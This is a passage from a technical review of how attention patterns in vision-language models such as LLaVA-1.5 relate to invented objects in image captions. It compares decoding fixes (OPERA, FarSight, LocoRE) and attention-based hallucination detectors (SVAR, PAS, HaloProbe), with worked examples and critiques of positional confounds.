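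The token propagation probability measures how localised attention is. It replaces the softmax with a straight-line approximation clipped at 0 and 1, and counts a token as active when its value falls between these limits. The probability that a token is active, over random inputs, estimates how likely its information is to reach other tokens. Attention is localised when only a few tokens have probabilities well above zero, and uniform when all tokens have similar probabilities.

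Which of these happens depends, in their derivation, on the eigenvalues of a matrix that combines the query and key parameters with the covariance of the tokens. Eigenvalues describe how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along particular directions:

| Eigenvalues | Attention |
|---|---|
| Close together, with an average away from zero | localised on a few anchors |
| Average of zero, with a finite spread | uniform |
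| Very large spread | propagation falls towards zero everywhere |

The derivation treats the tokens as independent draws from a single Gaussian distribution. Words in a caption depend heavily on each other, so the result is at best a rough guide to real attention.

Propagation probabilities tended to be higher in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP captions that contained a hallucination. Longer captions are more likely to contain one, so length could again explain part of the difference. Because the comparison is between whole captions, it also doesn't show whether propagation was higher at the invented word than elsewhere in the same caption.

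Tang and colleagues' method, TAME, adjusts the spread of the eigenvalues while the model generates text. They report that this reduces hallucinations without penalising summary tokens or adding inference time. If so, OPERA's success doesn't establish that summary tokens are harmful in themselves, because a different change to the attention mechanism gets a similar result and leaves those tokens in place.

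A second method, FarSight, treats the stripes as surplus attention. In *Seeing Far and Clearly*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare them with attention collapse, their term for punctuation and image background patches receiving far more attention than their content justifies. They add that the image's share of attention also decays with distance, the same positional explanation that *TokenPenalty* gives.

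FarSight puts "attention registers" in the part of the attention matrix that the mask normally blocks. A standard mask gives future tokens a score of minus infinity, so their weight after the softmax is exactly zero. FarSight instead gives them finite negative scores, $-\sigma$ for the next position, $-2\sigma$ for the one after and so on, where $\sigma$ is now a decay rate. After the softmax, it sets their weights to zero. Because the softmax gave the registers some of the attention, the weights on the current and earlier tokens sum to less than 1.

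The equation as written can't move attention from a full stop to the image. The registers add the same amount to the softmax denominator for every token in a row, so all the weights shrink by the same factor and their proportions don't change. The amount is also small. With the decay rate of 0.8 that Tang and colleagues use, the exponentials of all the registers add up to at most about 0.8, while the denominator in LLaVA-1.5 covers hundreds of tokens.

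The code printed in the FarSight paper also multiplies the real attention scores by the decay rate before the softmax, which flattens the distribution. In the earlier invented example, with 576 image tokens at 1, 40 prompt tokens at 5 and one sink at 2,000, the image's share was 21%. Multiplying every score by 0.8 reduces the sink's exponential to about 437 and each prompt token's to about 3.6, which raises the image's share to 50%. If the working code does this too, flattening probably accounts for more of FarSight's effect than the registers do.

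On LLaVA-1.5, FarSight lowered CHAIR_S from 48.0% to 41.6%, compared with 45.2% for OPERA. But OPERA had the lower CHAIR_I, 12.7% compared with 13.2% for FarSight. FarSight's captions were less likely to contain an invented object, but a slightly larger share of the objects they mentioned were invented. This could happen if they named fewer objects or if the invented objects were concentrated in fewer captions.

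The same paper gives a reason, unrelated to summary tokens, why one hallucination may lead to others. A model that has invented a bridge may go on to describe its handrails. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o read 500 captions sentence by sentence and decide whether later hallucinations followed logically from the first one. They report a high proportion of these "snowball" hallucinations, particularly in video captions. In the bridge example, both the columns of attention and the hallucinations would increase towards the end of the caption, even if the false sentence about the bridge caused all the later errors.

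### Attention multiplied by its gradient

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, question whether raw attention maps can separate right words from wrong ones. In an example from Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model, the map for the correct word "wallpaper" looked much like the map for the hallucinated word "blue". They argue that an attention weight shows only how the model distributed its attention, not how much the output depended on that attention.

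Their measure, which they call saliency, multiplies each weight by its gradient and takes the absolute value:

$$S = \left| A \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} \right|$$

Here $A$ is a head's grid of attention weights, $L$ is the loss for the word in question, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The gradient measures how much the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. Suppose a full stop has a weight of 0.40 and a gradient of 0.01, and the word "table" has a weight of 0.05 and a gradient of 0.50. The full stop would be much brighter on the attention map, but its saliency would be 0.004, compared with 0.025 for "table". A bright stripe can therefore have little influence on the next word.

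Zhang and colleagues computed saliency for about 12,000 generated tokens, with human labels for which ones were hallucinated. For each token they measured the saliency of the output token just before it:

| Model | Correct tokens | Hallucinated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.472 | 0.193 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.664 | 0.355 |
| InternVL-7B | 0.508 | 0.224 |

They conclude that hallucinations occur when the model loses its connection to its own recent text. The gap is large, but another of their results fits it poorly. They divided the tokens into ten ranges of saliency and found that the hallucination rate fell from 68–76% in the lowest range to 18–28% in the highest (0.9 to 1.0). But LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated tokens had a mean saliency of 0.193 and a standard deviation of 0.087, which puts 0.9 eight standard deviations above the mean. Unless the ranges use a different scale, the highest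 range should contain almost no hallucinated tokens, yet they make up at least 18% of it.

The study attributes the model's errors to too little dependence on its own previous words, while OPERA attributes them to too much. OPERA penalises heavy attention to one recent token, while the study's LocoRE method multiplies the attention weights on all the most recent output tokens by 1.15 in LLaVA-1.5. A companion method, SGRS, rejects a candidate word if its saliency is below 60% of the recent average.

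Zhang and colleagues list the results on LLaVA-1.5-7B side by side:

| Method | What it does | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.0% | 13.9% |
| OPERA | avoids captions with strong stripes | 45.2% | 12.7% |
| FarSight | adds register slots to the softmax | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| TAME | adjusts the spread of the eigenvalues | 41.3% | 12.2% |
| LocoRE | strengthens attention to recent words | 38.4% | 10.2% |
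| SGRS and LocoRE | also rejects words with low saliency | 35.6% | 8.2% |

Small gaps in this table may not mean much. In another table in the same paper, OPERA has a CHAIR_S of 47.0%, against 51.0% for beam search. OPERA's captions were shorter (an average length of 95.3 against 102.2) but covered more of the real objects (a recall of 78.5% against 75.2%), which suggests that OPERA does not gain only by naming fewer things.

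Weakening and strengthening attention to recent text can both reduce hallucinations because the two methods change different attention weights. OPERA targets a single column, often under a punctuation mark, whereas LocoRE raises the weights on both content words and punctuation. If attention to the full stop is mostly surplus and attention to content words is useful, both interventions could help. Zhong and colleagues found that words for real objects attend more to the generated text, which fits this reading and agrees better with the saliency result than with OPERA's idea of over-trust. But a method can also lower CHAIR by making the model's wording more cautious, which would be little evidence for either theory.

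Strengthening attention to the caption too much can increase hallucination. When Zhang and colleagues combined SGRS with a LocoRE gain that doubled the weights on recent tokens, CHAIR_S rose to 50.2%, above the unmodified model's 48.0%. They also scaled down the saliency of correct, highly salient tokens, and at 20% of the original value, CHAIR_S rose from 35.6% to 56.0%. Saliency is the product of an attention weight and a gradient, but the model uses only the weight when it writes. The description doesn't make clear whether they weakened the attention itself or only the score that SGRS uses to reject words. Only a change to the attention itself would be causal evidence that the model's errors depend on it.

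Saliency could also be low for a correct word, such as "fork", that the model takes from the image with very little dependence on the preceding words, and SGRS might then reject it. Hallucinated words can also have high saliency. Zhang and colleagues show an example in Qwen2-VL-7B, where the correct answer was a traffic cone, and attribute such cases to overconfidence. OPERA's account would also explain them, since a model that follows its own text too closely should produce wrong words that depend strongly on that text.

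Huang and colleagues tested OPERA only on models from 2023. Zhang and colleagues also tested LocoRE on newer models. LocoRE lowered CHAIR_S from 27.2% to 23.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 43.6% to 41.8% on the 32-billion-parameter version. Both reductions are much smaller than the 9.6 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

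## Detectors built on the total attention paid to the image

OPERA and the methods that followed it change what the model writes, whereas a detector only scores each object word in the caption so that a program can flag the doubtful ones. Attention weights are convenient for this because the model computes them anyway. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SVAR, a detector that sums image attention over middle layers, took 13 milliseconds on LLaVA-1.5-7B, while the model took 1.9 seconds to write the answer.

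### Two stages in the middle layers

Before they built SVAR, Jiang and colleagues looked for the layers where the model attends to the image most. They used their 2,000 COCO captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which contain about 6,200 object words, and counted only the first token of names that span several tokens. For the real objects, image attention was consistently high from layer 5 to layer 26, counting from 0. It was also high in layer 0, though this was not the case in Shikra or MiniGPT-4.

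They split this range in two with the logit lens. They applied the lens to the output of each layer's attention heads to see how strongly that output favoured the object word the model was about to write. The support was low in layers 5 to 18 and higher in layers 19 to 26. The image tokens also began to yield words that matched their patches at about layer 19.

According to Jiang and colleagues, the position that will produce the object word collects information from the image in layers 5 to 18 ("visual information enrichment"), and the model interprets that information as words in layers 19 to 26 ("semantic refinement"). *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) also found that LLaVA-1.5 draws object information from the image mainly in the middle layers.

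The evidence for high image attention is much firmer than the evidence for what the two stages do. Low support may mean only that the lens misses information the model is already using. Jiang and colleagues put the enrichment stage at layers 3 to 13 in Shikra and 3 to 14 in MiniGPT-4, but they acknowledge that choosing the boundaries is somewhat subjective.

### The SVAR score

In one caption, the real objects "bus" and "car" had visibly more image attention in layers 5 to 18 than the invented "people" and "fire hydrant". SVAR turns this observation into a number, where $H$ is the number of heads in each layer:

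$$\text{SVAR}_{5-18}(y) = \sum_{\ell=5}^{18} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y)$$

Here is the calculation for the word "fork" in a toy model with two heads and a range of only three layers, using invented numbers:

| Layer | Image attention, head 1 | Image attention, head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
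| **Sum** | | | **0.30** |

If "broccoli" scores 0.42 in the same caption, the detector treats "fork" as the more suspicious word. With 14 layers the highest possible score is 14, which would mean that every head gave all its attention to the image. Real scores are far lower. Dividing the averages that Jiang and colleagues report by the number of layers gives the image's typical share of attention:

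| Model | Layers | SVAR, real | SVAR, invented | Share per layer, real | Share per layer, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 12% | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 11% | 8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 3–14 | 2.25 | 1.67 | 19% | 14% |
| Shikra | 3–13 | 5.86 | 5.43 | 53% | 49% |

Average attention to the image is higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones in all four models. Shikra gives the image about half of its attention whether the object is real or not, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this weakens the detector on that model.

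For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a t-test on this gap gave a p-value of about 10⁻²¹³, but with more than 6,000 words, even a small gap would be statistically significant. The t-statistic of 32.4 implies that the two averages are about 0.9 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random word for a real object would outscore a random word for an invented one 74% of the time, which matches the AUROC that Jiang and colleagues report.

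The SVAR detectors had an average precision (also called AUPRC) of 88%, against about 70% for guessing, with real objects as the positive class. The baseline, internal confidence, applies the logit lens to every image token in every layer and takes the highest probability it finds for the object word. SVAR improved on the baseline's AUROC by 8.8% and on its average precision by 3.5%.

Jiang and colleagues chose the layers and scored the detector on the same 2,000 captions, which could have inflated the result, but tests on new samples suggest it didn't. On 5,000 COCO images, Lai and colleagues got an AUROC of 74.0% for the same model, and Park and Li (2025), in *GLSim*, got 74.7%. Park and Li's average precision was higher, at 91.2%, but 78% of their words named real objects. In both tests, SVAR's average precision covered about 59% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score.

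### A network that sees every head

SVAR gives every head and layer in its range equal weight. In the toy example, a word with the values of the two heads swapped would also score 0.30, even if one of those heads were a far better guide than the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a small two-layer neural network on the separate values. For layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 32 heads each, that means 448 numbers per word. They trained it on 80% of the labelled words, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for other layer ranges:

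| Layers | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 82.61% | 89.57% | 66.22% |
| 5–18 | 84.46% | 90.19% | 72.34% |
| 19–26 | 81.49% | 87.34% | 68.88% |
| 27–31 | 77.72% | 84.30% | 63.56% |
| 0–31 | 84.46% | 90.28% | 71.28% |

(Recall here must be the share of invented objects that the network found. If it were the share of real ones, a recall of 72% would cap the accuracy at about 80%.)

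For layers 5 to 18, the network's AUROC is 16 points higher than that of the plain sum. Even the last five layers, which have low image attention and which Jiang and colleagues associate with grammar, gave an AUROC of 84.30%. The pattern of attention across heads therefore contains a lot of information that is lost in the total.

It is less clear that layers 5 to 18 are special. They scored highest of the four separate ranges, which Jiang and colleagues take as support for the enrichment stage, but layers 0 to 4 scored only 0.6 points lower. The test set had about 1,250 words, so each AUROC is uncertain by roughly one point. On the two-stage account, the model has barely begun to collect visual information in layers 0 to 4, so the network's success there needs another explanation. It may have learned to estimate how far into the caption a word appears, since the image's share of attention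 falls as the caption grows. The network can learn any pattern that correlates with the labels, even one unrelated to whether the model is using the image.

### Counting attention to the caption

In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much attention an object word gives to the caption written so far, which they call the "prelim", and treat a high value as a sign of possible hallucination. They hypothesize that a model sometimes stops basing its next word on the image, perhaps because the image is hard to interpret, and infers objects from its own earlier text.

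They first expressed this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $Y_k$ be the next word, $v$ the image, $t$ the instruction and $y_{<k}$ the caption so far:

$$I(v; Y_k \mid y_{<k}, t) = H(Y_k \mid y_{<k}, t) - H(Y_k \mid y_{<k}, v, t)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words and low when it concentrates it on one. If adding the image hardly lowers the entropy, the image has little influence on the word, and the detector flags the word.

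The last term comes directly from the model, but the model has no prediction that leaves the image out. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues estimated one by averaging the model's predictions for the same caption paired with other photographs, using one random photograph for each object category in the dataset. COCO has 80 categories, so scoring a caption takes 80 extra passes through the model, which makes the method impractical.

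The entropy difference also misses cases where the image changes the predicted word but not the entropy. Suppose the averaged prediction is 90% "fork" and 10% "spoon", and the prediction with the actual photograph is 10% "fork" and 90% "spoon". The entropy is the same in both, so the difference is zero. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues avoided this problem by trying two alternatives, the KL divergence, which compares the two distributions word by word, and the change in the object word's own logit.

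They then replaced the whole calculation with a sum of attention weights, the prelim attention score (PAS):

$$\text{PAS}(y_k) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1} a_j^{(0,h)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens before the caption starts and $H$ is the number of heads. The 0 stands for the first layer, which tended to work best in the paper's comparison of layers on COCO. PAS rests on the same hypothesis as the mutual information and needs no extra passes, but the derivation does not connect the two, so PAS is not an approximation of the mutual information.

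The table gives the AUROC of each score on 5,000 COCO images. The last column averages over the three models and two datasets, the other being 5,823 images from Pascal VOC, which has 20 object categories:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra | Average, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy difference | 71.7% | 84.0% | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| KL divergence | 73.8% | 86.5% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
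| Logit difference | 76.6% | 88.1% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| SVAR | 81.5% | 88.0% | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| PAS | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

PAS had the best average score and varied least between models. Its lead over SVAR comes mostly from Shikra, and on MiniGPT-4 both SVAR and the logit difference beat it on COCO. The decoding method made little difference, and scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed between 83.5% and 84.2% under greedy decoding, beam search and two kinds of random sampling.

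The choice of layer 0 doesn't fit the hypothesis well. No attention has taken place before the first layer, so the query there comes from the embedding of a single word, such as the "a" before "fork". The attention weights depend on that word, the words already in the caption, the image tokens from the connecting network, and the positions of all these tokens. A high PAS in layer 0 can't result from the model failing to find a fork in the image and then relying on its own text, because no earlier layer has attended to the image.

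PAS also appears to contradict Zhong and colleagues, who found that real objects give more attention to the generated text than invented ones do. Both findings could hold because invented objects tend to come later, when there are more caption tokens to attend to. Their total attention to the text could therefore be higher overall, even if real objects have the higher total at any given caption length.

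### Four shares of one total

SVAR and PAS look like opposite measurements, but the softmax links them. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues divide the input into a marker that starts the sequence, the image, the instruction and the caption so far. In every head the four shares add up to 1:

$$s_{\text{start}} + s_{\text{image}} + s_{\text{instruction}} + s_{\text{caption}} = 1$$

Whatever the caption gains, the other three must lose between them. In the invented example below, "fork" comes later in the caption than "broccoli". The softmax exponentials of the caption tokens add up to three times as much as they did for "broccoli", and all the others are unchanged:

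| Word | Start marker | Image | Instruction | Caption so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| broccoli | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| fork | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

A detector that flags words with a high caption share would flag "fork", as would one that flags words with a low share in any of the other columns. If the words in a dataset differed only in this way, all four detectors would have the same AUROC.

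LLaVA-1.5-7B comes close to this in layer 0. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested each share as a detector on COCO:

| Share of attention in layer 0 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption so far (PAS) | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.5% |
| Instruction | 83.9% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Image | 84.1% | 85.3% | 77.0% |
| Start marker | 83.1% | 85.4% | 82.1% |

The start marker has the same vector in every run, whatever the photograph or caption, yet attention to it separates real from invented objects with an AUROC of 83.1% on LLaVA-1.5. A score this high shows that a signal differs between the two groups of words in these captions, but it doesn't explain the difference, so it is not enough to conclude that models invent objects because they attend too little to the start marker.

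Hoang-Xuan and colleagues argue that low image attention is only a symptom of hallucination and that high attention to the caption is a more direct signal. Their main evidence is that, in layer 0, the caption's share of attention detected hallucinations with an average score of 84.8%, against 82.1% for the image's share. Almost all of that gap comes from one model, Shikra. Over all layers the scores differ more, but neither share is consistently better. The caption's share scored higher on LLaVA-1.5 (83.7% against 75.0%), and the image's share scored higher on MiniGPT-4 (88.7% against 86.2%). Even a consistent lead would show only which share tracks the hallucination labels more closely.

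Token position could affect all of these attention shares. *HaloProbe* (2026) calls it a confounder in comparisons of average image attention, and Chen and colleagues found that a word's position alone detects hallucinated objects about as well as SVAR or PAS.

### Disagreements between tests

Published scores for the same detector can differ by more than the gaps between competing detectors. GLSim, which Park and Li introduced, compares the object word's hidden vector with those of the last instruction token and of the image tokens that best match the word. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, reran both GLSim and SVAR. All the results below are AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO captions:

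| Tested by | SVAR | GLSim |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 74% | |
| Park and Li | 74.7% | 83.7% |
| Lai and colleagues | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | 81.5% | 64.1% |
| Wen and colleagues | 80.9% | 52.9% |

SVAR's results fall into two groups about seven points apart, and GLSim's range from nearly useless to better than SVAR's. The differences probably come from implementation details, such as which layers a detector reads or which mention of an object it scores. Chen and colleagues got 81.1% for SVAR and 83.5% for GLSim, so neither half of the table is entirely right. PAS's 2.7-point lead over SVAR on this model is small compared with these differences.

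SVAR works on newer models, though unevenly. Park and Li got 70.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.8% on InternVL3-8B, and Lai and colleagues got 75.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B. Lai and colleagues' average precision was higher on Qwen3-VL (93.4%) than on LLaVA-1.5 (91.3%), but guessing would have given about 89% on Qwen3-VL because only about 11% of its object words were invented. The higher figure therefore mostly reflects a model that invents fewer objects.

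SVAR's performance also depends on the images and the task. On Objects365, a dataset with 365 object categories, Park and Li found that its AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell to 64.9%. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, Lai and colleagues got 51.6%, about the same as guessing, while Wen and colleagues got 70.2%. Both POPE results were weaker than those for captions, possibly because a short answer has almost no earlier text to compete with the image for attention.

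*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) criticizes SVAR for measuring the quantity of attention and ignoring its quality. Wen and colleagues' detector, CADMP, discards the quantity by rescaling the weights on the image tokens to sum to 1 in every layer. It then measures how much their distribution changes from one layer to the next. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these changes were larger for invented objects, particularly around layers 8 to 16. CADMP also greys out the parts of the image that had the most attention just before the largest change and measures how far the word's probability falls. A small trained network combines the results.

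CADMP outperformed SVAR on COCO captions, reaching 87.4% against 80.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 82.6% against 74.2% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The comparison somewhat favours CADMP because, unlike SVAR, it learns from labelled examples and runs the model a second time on the altered image.

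## Comparing real and invented objects at the same place in the caption

Attention to the image falls as a caption grows, and invented objects tend to appear late in the caption. Invented objects would therefore have lower average image attention than real ones even if the model attended to the image equally for both at each token position. A fair comparison has to match words by token position.

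In *HaloProbe* (ICML 2026), Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues compared the image attention of real and invented objects at the same token positions. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 COCO photographs in detail, used CHAIR to label the object words as real or invented, and averaged each word's image attention over layers 5 to 18, the range that SVAR uses. At most token positions, invented objects had at least as much image attention as real ones, but the average over all positions was higher for real objects.

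### How the average reverses

Invented numbers show how both results can hold. Suppose we split each caption into an early half and a late half:

| | Attention, early | Attention, late | Share of mentions that come early | Average over all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Invented objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Invented objects have slightly more attention in both halves. Their overall average is still much lower, because most of them come late, when every word gives the image little attention. In general, the average for a class $y$ (real or invented) weights the attention at each position $t$ by the share of that class's words that appear there:

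$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\, \mathbb{E}[A \mid y, t]$$

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can make a poor detector look useful. If we draw one real and one invented object at random from the example, the real one has higher attention in 64% of pairs, so a detector that flags low attention has an AUROC of 64%. It does better than chance only because it separates early words from late ones. If we draw both objects from the same half of the caption, the invented one always has higher attention, and the AUROC is 0%.

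Jiang and colleagues pool their SVAR averages in this way. Their supplement plots where real and invented objects occur in the caption, but their t-test does not account for position. *IKOD* (2025) reports a similar pattern in eight models. On 500 COCO captions, invented objects came 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones, and their mean image attention was 0.1% to 9.7% lower. The paper attributes this to dilution, but a difference in position alone could produce the same figures.

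In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi and colleagues averaged attention over only the 20 image patches, out of 576, that received the most from each word, whereas SVAR sums attention over all of them. A word with 0.20 of its attention on the image, including 0.15 on its top 20 patches, would score higher in *HaloProbe* but lower in SVAR than a word with 0.25 on the image and only 0.10 on its top 20. They suggest that attention sinks among the image tokens explain the high values for invented objects, and a measure limited to the top patches would be particularly sensitive to sinks. The reversal might therefore be weaker for total image attention.

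For first mentions of an object, attention to the image in the first ten layers fell quickly with position in the caption and hardly differed between real and invented objects. In the last ten layers, it stayed fairly level and was sometimes higher for invented objects. When attention barely changes with position, pooling across positions can't distort the average much. This fits a pooled comparison in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, which found similar image attention for real and invented objects in layers 20 to 27 of the same model.

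### Repeated mentions

A caption may also mention a real object, such as a woman, in its first sentence and again in its third, but it usually mentions an invented object only once. The model attends more to the image at an object's first mention than at later ones, presumably because it can copy a repeated word from its own text.

At any given position, then, a larger share of the invented objects are first mentions, which raises their average attention. Suppose that around token 60 every first mention has an attention of 0.14 and every repeat 0.08, whether the object is real or invented. If 40% of the real mentions there are first mentions and 90% of the invented ones are, the averages are 0.104 for real objects and 0.134 for invented ones.

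Repetition therefore distorts the comparison in the opposite direction from position. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, most of the gap disappeared, so the higher attention to the image for invented objects is also largely an artefact. With both effects controlled, average attention to the image is about the same for real and invented objects.

Scoring only first mentions rules out repetition as an explanation for a detector's performance, but not position in the caption. Chen and colleagues scored only first mentions and edited captions to separate position from content. They attributed about 93% of the resulting shift in SVAR scores to position. Detectors for text-only language models have a similar problem with answer length. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), wrong answers tend to be longer, and simple length statistics often detect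 them as well as more sophisticated methods do.

### A detector in two parts

Position and repetition help to predict which objects are invented, so a detector that ignores them loses useful information. But a neural network that receives them along with thousands of attention values may learn little beyond these easy clues. It may also learn to label every object real, since about 85% of the object mentions in the sample were. Zohrabi and colleagues therefore built their detector, HaloProbe, from two separately trained networks.

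The larger network has two layers and takes 4,102 inputs for each object word. Of these, 4,096 are the mean and entropy (how evenly the attention spreads) of each attention head's weights on its 20 most attended image patches. They cover all 1,024 of the model's heads, both at the step that produces the word and at the step after it. Three inputs measure how confident the model was in its prediction. The last three are the word's position, how many times the caption mentions the object, and whether this is the first mention.

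Before training this network, they duplicated examples of the rarer class until real and invented objects were equally common at each combination of position and repetition. In the balanced data, a word's position alone doesn't help predict whether the object is real. Position can still help the network interpret the attention values, since a weight that is low for an early word may be normal for a late one. The network's output, $f$, estimates the probability that the object is real in this balanced data.

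The smaller network takes only position and repetition as input, with no information from inside the vision-language model. It is trained on the original data, in which real objects are far more common. Its output, $g$, is the probability that an object with a given position and repetition is real.

Bayes' rule combines the two. Because the balanced data has equal numbers of both classes, the ratio $f/(1-f)$ estimates how much more likely the internal signals are for a real object than for an invented one. Multiplying it by the odds from the smaller network, $g/(1-g)$, gives the odds that the object is real. As a probability, this is

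$$p = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the larger network gives 0.6 for "broccoli", and the smaller one gives 0.9 because the word comes early in the caption. The numerator is 0.54 and the denominator is 0.54 + 0.04, so the probability that the broccoli is real is 0.93. The table keeps the internal evidence the same and changes only the estimate from position and repetition:

| $f$ | $g$ | Probability that the object is real |
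|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.39 |

With a cut-off of 50%, the detector would flag the object in the last row even though the internal signals suggest it is slightly more likely to be real than not. It would flag an object with $g = 0.9$ only if $f$ fell below 0.1.

The derivation works because duplicating examples changes how common each class is without changing the distribution of attention within it. But invented objects are rare early in a caption, and copying the few examples adds no new information, so the network's estimates are probably least reliable there.

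### How well it detects invented objects

HaloProbe had an AUROC of 93.5% and an accuracy of 90.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its AUROC was 91.8% on Shikra and 93.6% on MiniGPT-4. Zohrabi and colleagues compared the LLaVA result with results for other detectors that they took from other papers. The strongest of those detectors was a network that Jiang and colleagues trained on image attention in every head. HaloProbe's AUROC was 3.3 points higher than that network's, and its accuracy was 5.5 points higher.

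The accuracies aren't directly comparable, although HaloProbe argues that the figures are because all the samples come from COCO. When all its inputs were replaced with random noise, HaloProbe still had an accuracy of 84.6%, because it could call every object real. In Jiang and colleagues' data, only about 70% of the object words were real, so calling every object real would have scored about 70%. HaloProbe beat its baseline by about 5 points, and the older network beat its own by about 14. The AUROC gap of 3.3 points is a better comparison because AUROC doesn't reward guessing the common class, though different samples could still account for some of the gap.

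The comparison with *EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which had an accuracy of 78.8%, is weaker still, because it used 200 COCO images selected for consistently leading the model to invent objects.

HaloProbe's recall of 95.8% is the share of real objects it identified correctly, since real objects are its positive class. With a precision of 92.5% and real objects making up about 85% of the total, this implies that it caught only about 57% of the invented objects. A lower threshold for flagging an object as invented would catch more of them but also flag more real ones.

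Zohrabi and colleagues measured what each type of input contributes by replacing the others with noise:

| Inputs left in place | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Attention and confidence | 88.1% | 92.1% |
| Confidence, position and repetition | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| Position and repetition | 83.9% | 81.7% |
| None | 84.6% | 50.1% |

The attention of individual heads contributes far more here than position and repetition do. This is consistent with the finding that average attention is a poor guide, because averaging discards the pattern across heads.

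But that pattern may also reveal where in the caption a word comes, so the AUROC of 92.1% could owe something to position even though the network never received it as an input. A test on data with equal numbers of real and invented objects at each position deals with this better. There, the larger network's AUROC was 87.7%, compared with 92.3% on the original mix. Position seems to account for part of its success, but the heads still carry a strong signal without it. (The test balanced the classes by position, so repetition may still have helped.)

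On that test, training on balanced data barely changed AUROC, which was 87.6% for a network trained on the original mix, but it raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%. Balancing changed where the network separated real from invented objects much more than how well it ranked the words.

Zohrabi and colleagues also built a test that reverses the usual link between position and hallucination. They took invented objects only from positions 10 to 30 and real objects only from positions 110 to 130, so a rule that labels early objects real and late ones invented would get nearly all of them wrong. HaloProbe's average accuracy was 62.3%, while a network with ordinary training managed 52.7%, close to guessing. The two-part design helps, but the detector is still not very good at detecting invented objects near the start of a caption.

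### Choosing and editing captions

The detector only reads the model's signals, so researchers can use it to reduce hallucinations without changing the model. Zohrabi and colleagues did this in two ways. They preferred this to changing the attention weights, which made LLaVA-1.5's captions more repetitive in their tests.

One method has the model write five random continuations of up to 20 tokens each. HaloProbe checks the objects in every continuation, the program keeps the one with the best score, and the model continues from there. Leaving aside two small terms for the detector's confidence, the score is

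$$S = n_{\text{invented}} - 0.1\, n_{\text{real}}$$

and the lowest value wins. A continuation with four real objects and one suspected invention scores 0.6, while one with two real objects and no inventions scores −0.2. One suspected invention therefore cancels out ten real objects, which favours cautious text.

The other method edits the caption after the model finishes it. HaloProbe marks the objects it classifies as invented, and GPT-5 removes them, making small changes to the grammar where necessary. This method also works with greedy decoding, which produces no alternatives to choose from.

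Both methods reduced hallucinations on 500 images that they hadn't used for training, in older and newer models alike:

| Model | Method | CHAIR_S before | CHAIR_S after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | choosing | 52.0% | 25.2% | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | editing | 51.6% | 17.6% | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | choosing | 25.8% | 15.6% | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | editing | 24.8% | 12.2% | 74.6 | 74.6 |
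| InternVL3.5 | choosing | 34.6% | 15.0% | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | editing | 31.6% | 16.6% | 74.5 | 75.7 |

(The "before" figures for choosing are for ordinary beam search, and those for editing are for greedy decoding.)

The newer models started with far fewer hallucinations, but the detector still cut their CHAIR_S by 40% to 57%. This is good evidence that its signals aren't specific to models from 2023. F1 scores barely changed even though the captions had fewer invented objects, so they must also have lost some real ones. For LLaVA-1.5, editing lowered CHAIR_I from 15.2% to 5.2%, so if precision is one minus CHAIR_I, recall must have fallen from about 67% to 62%.

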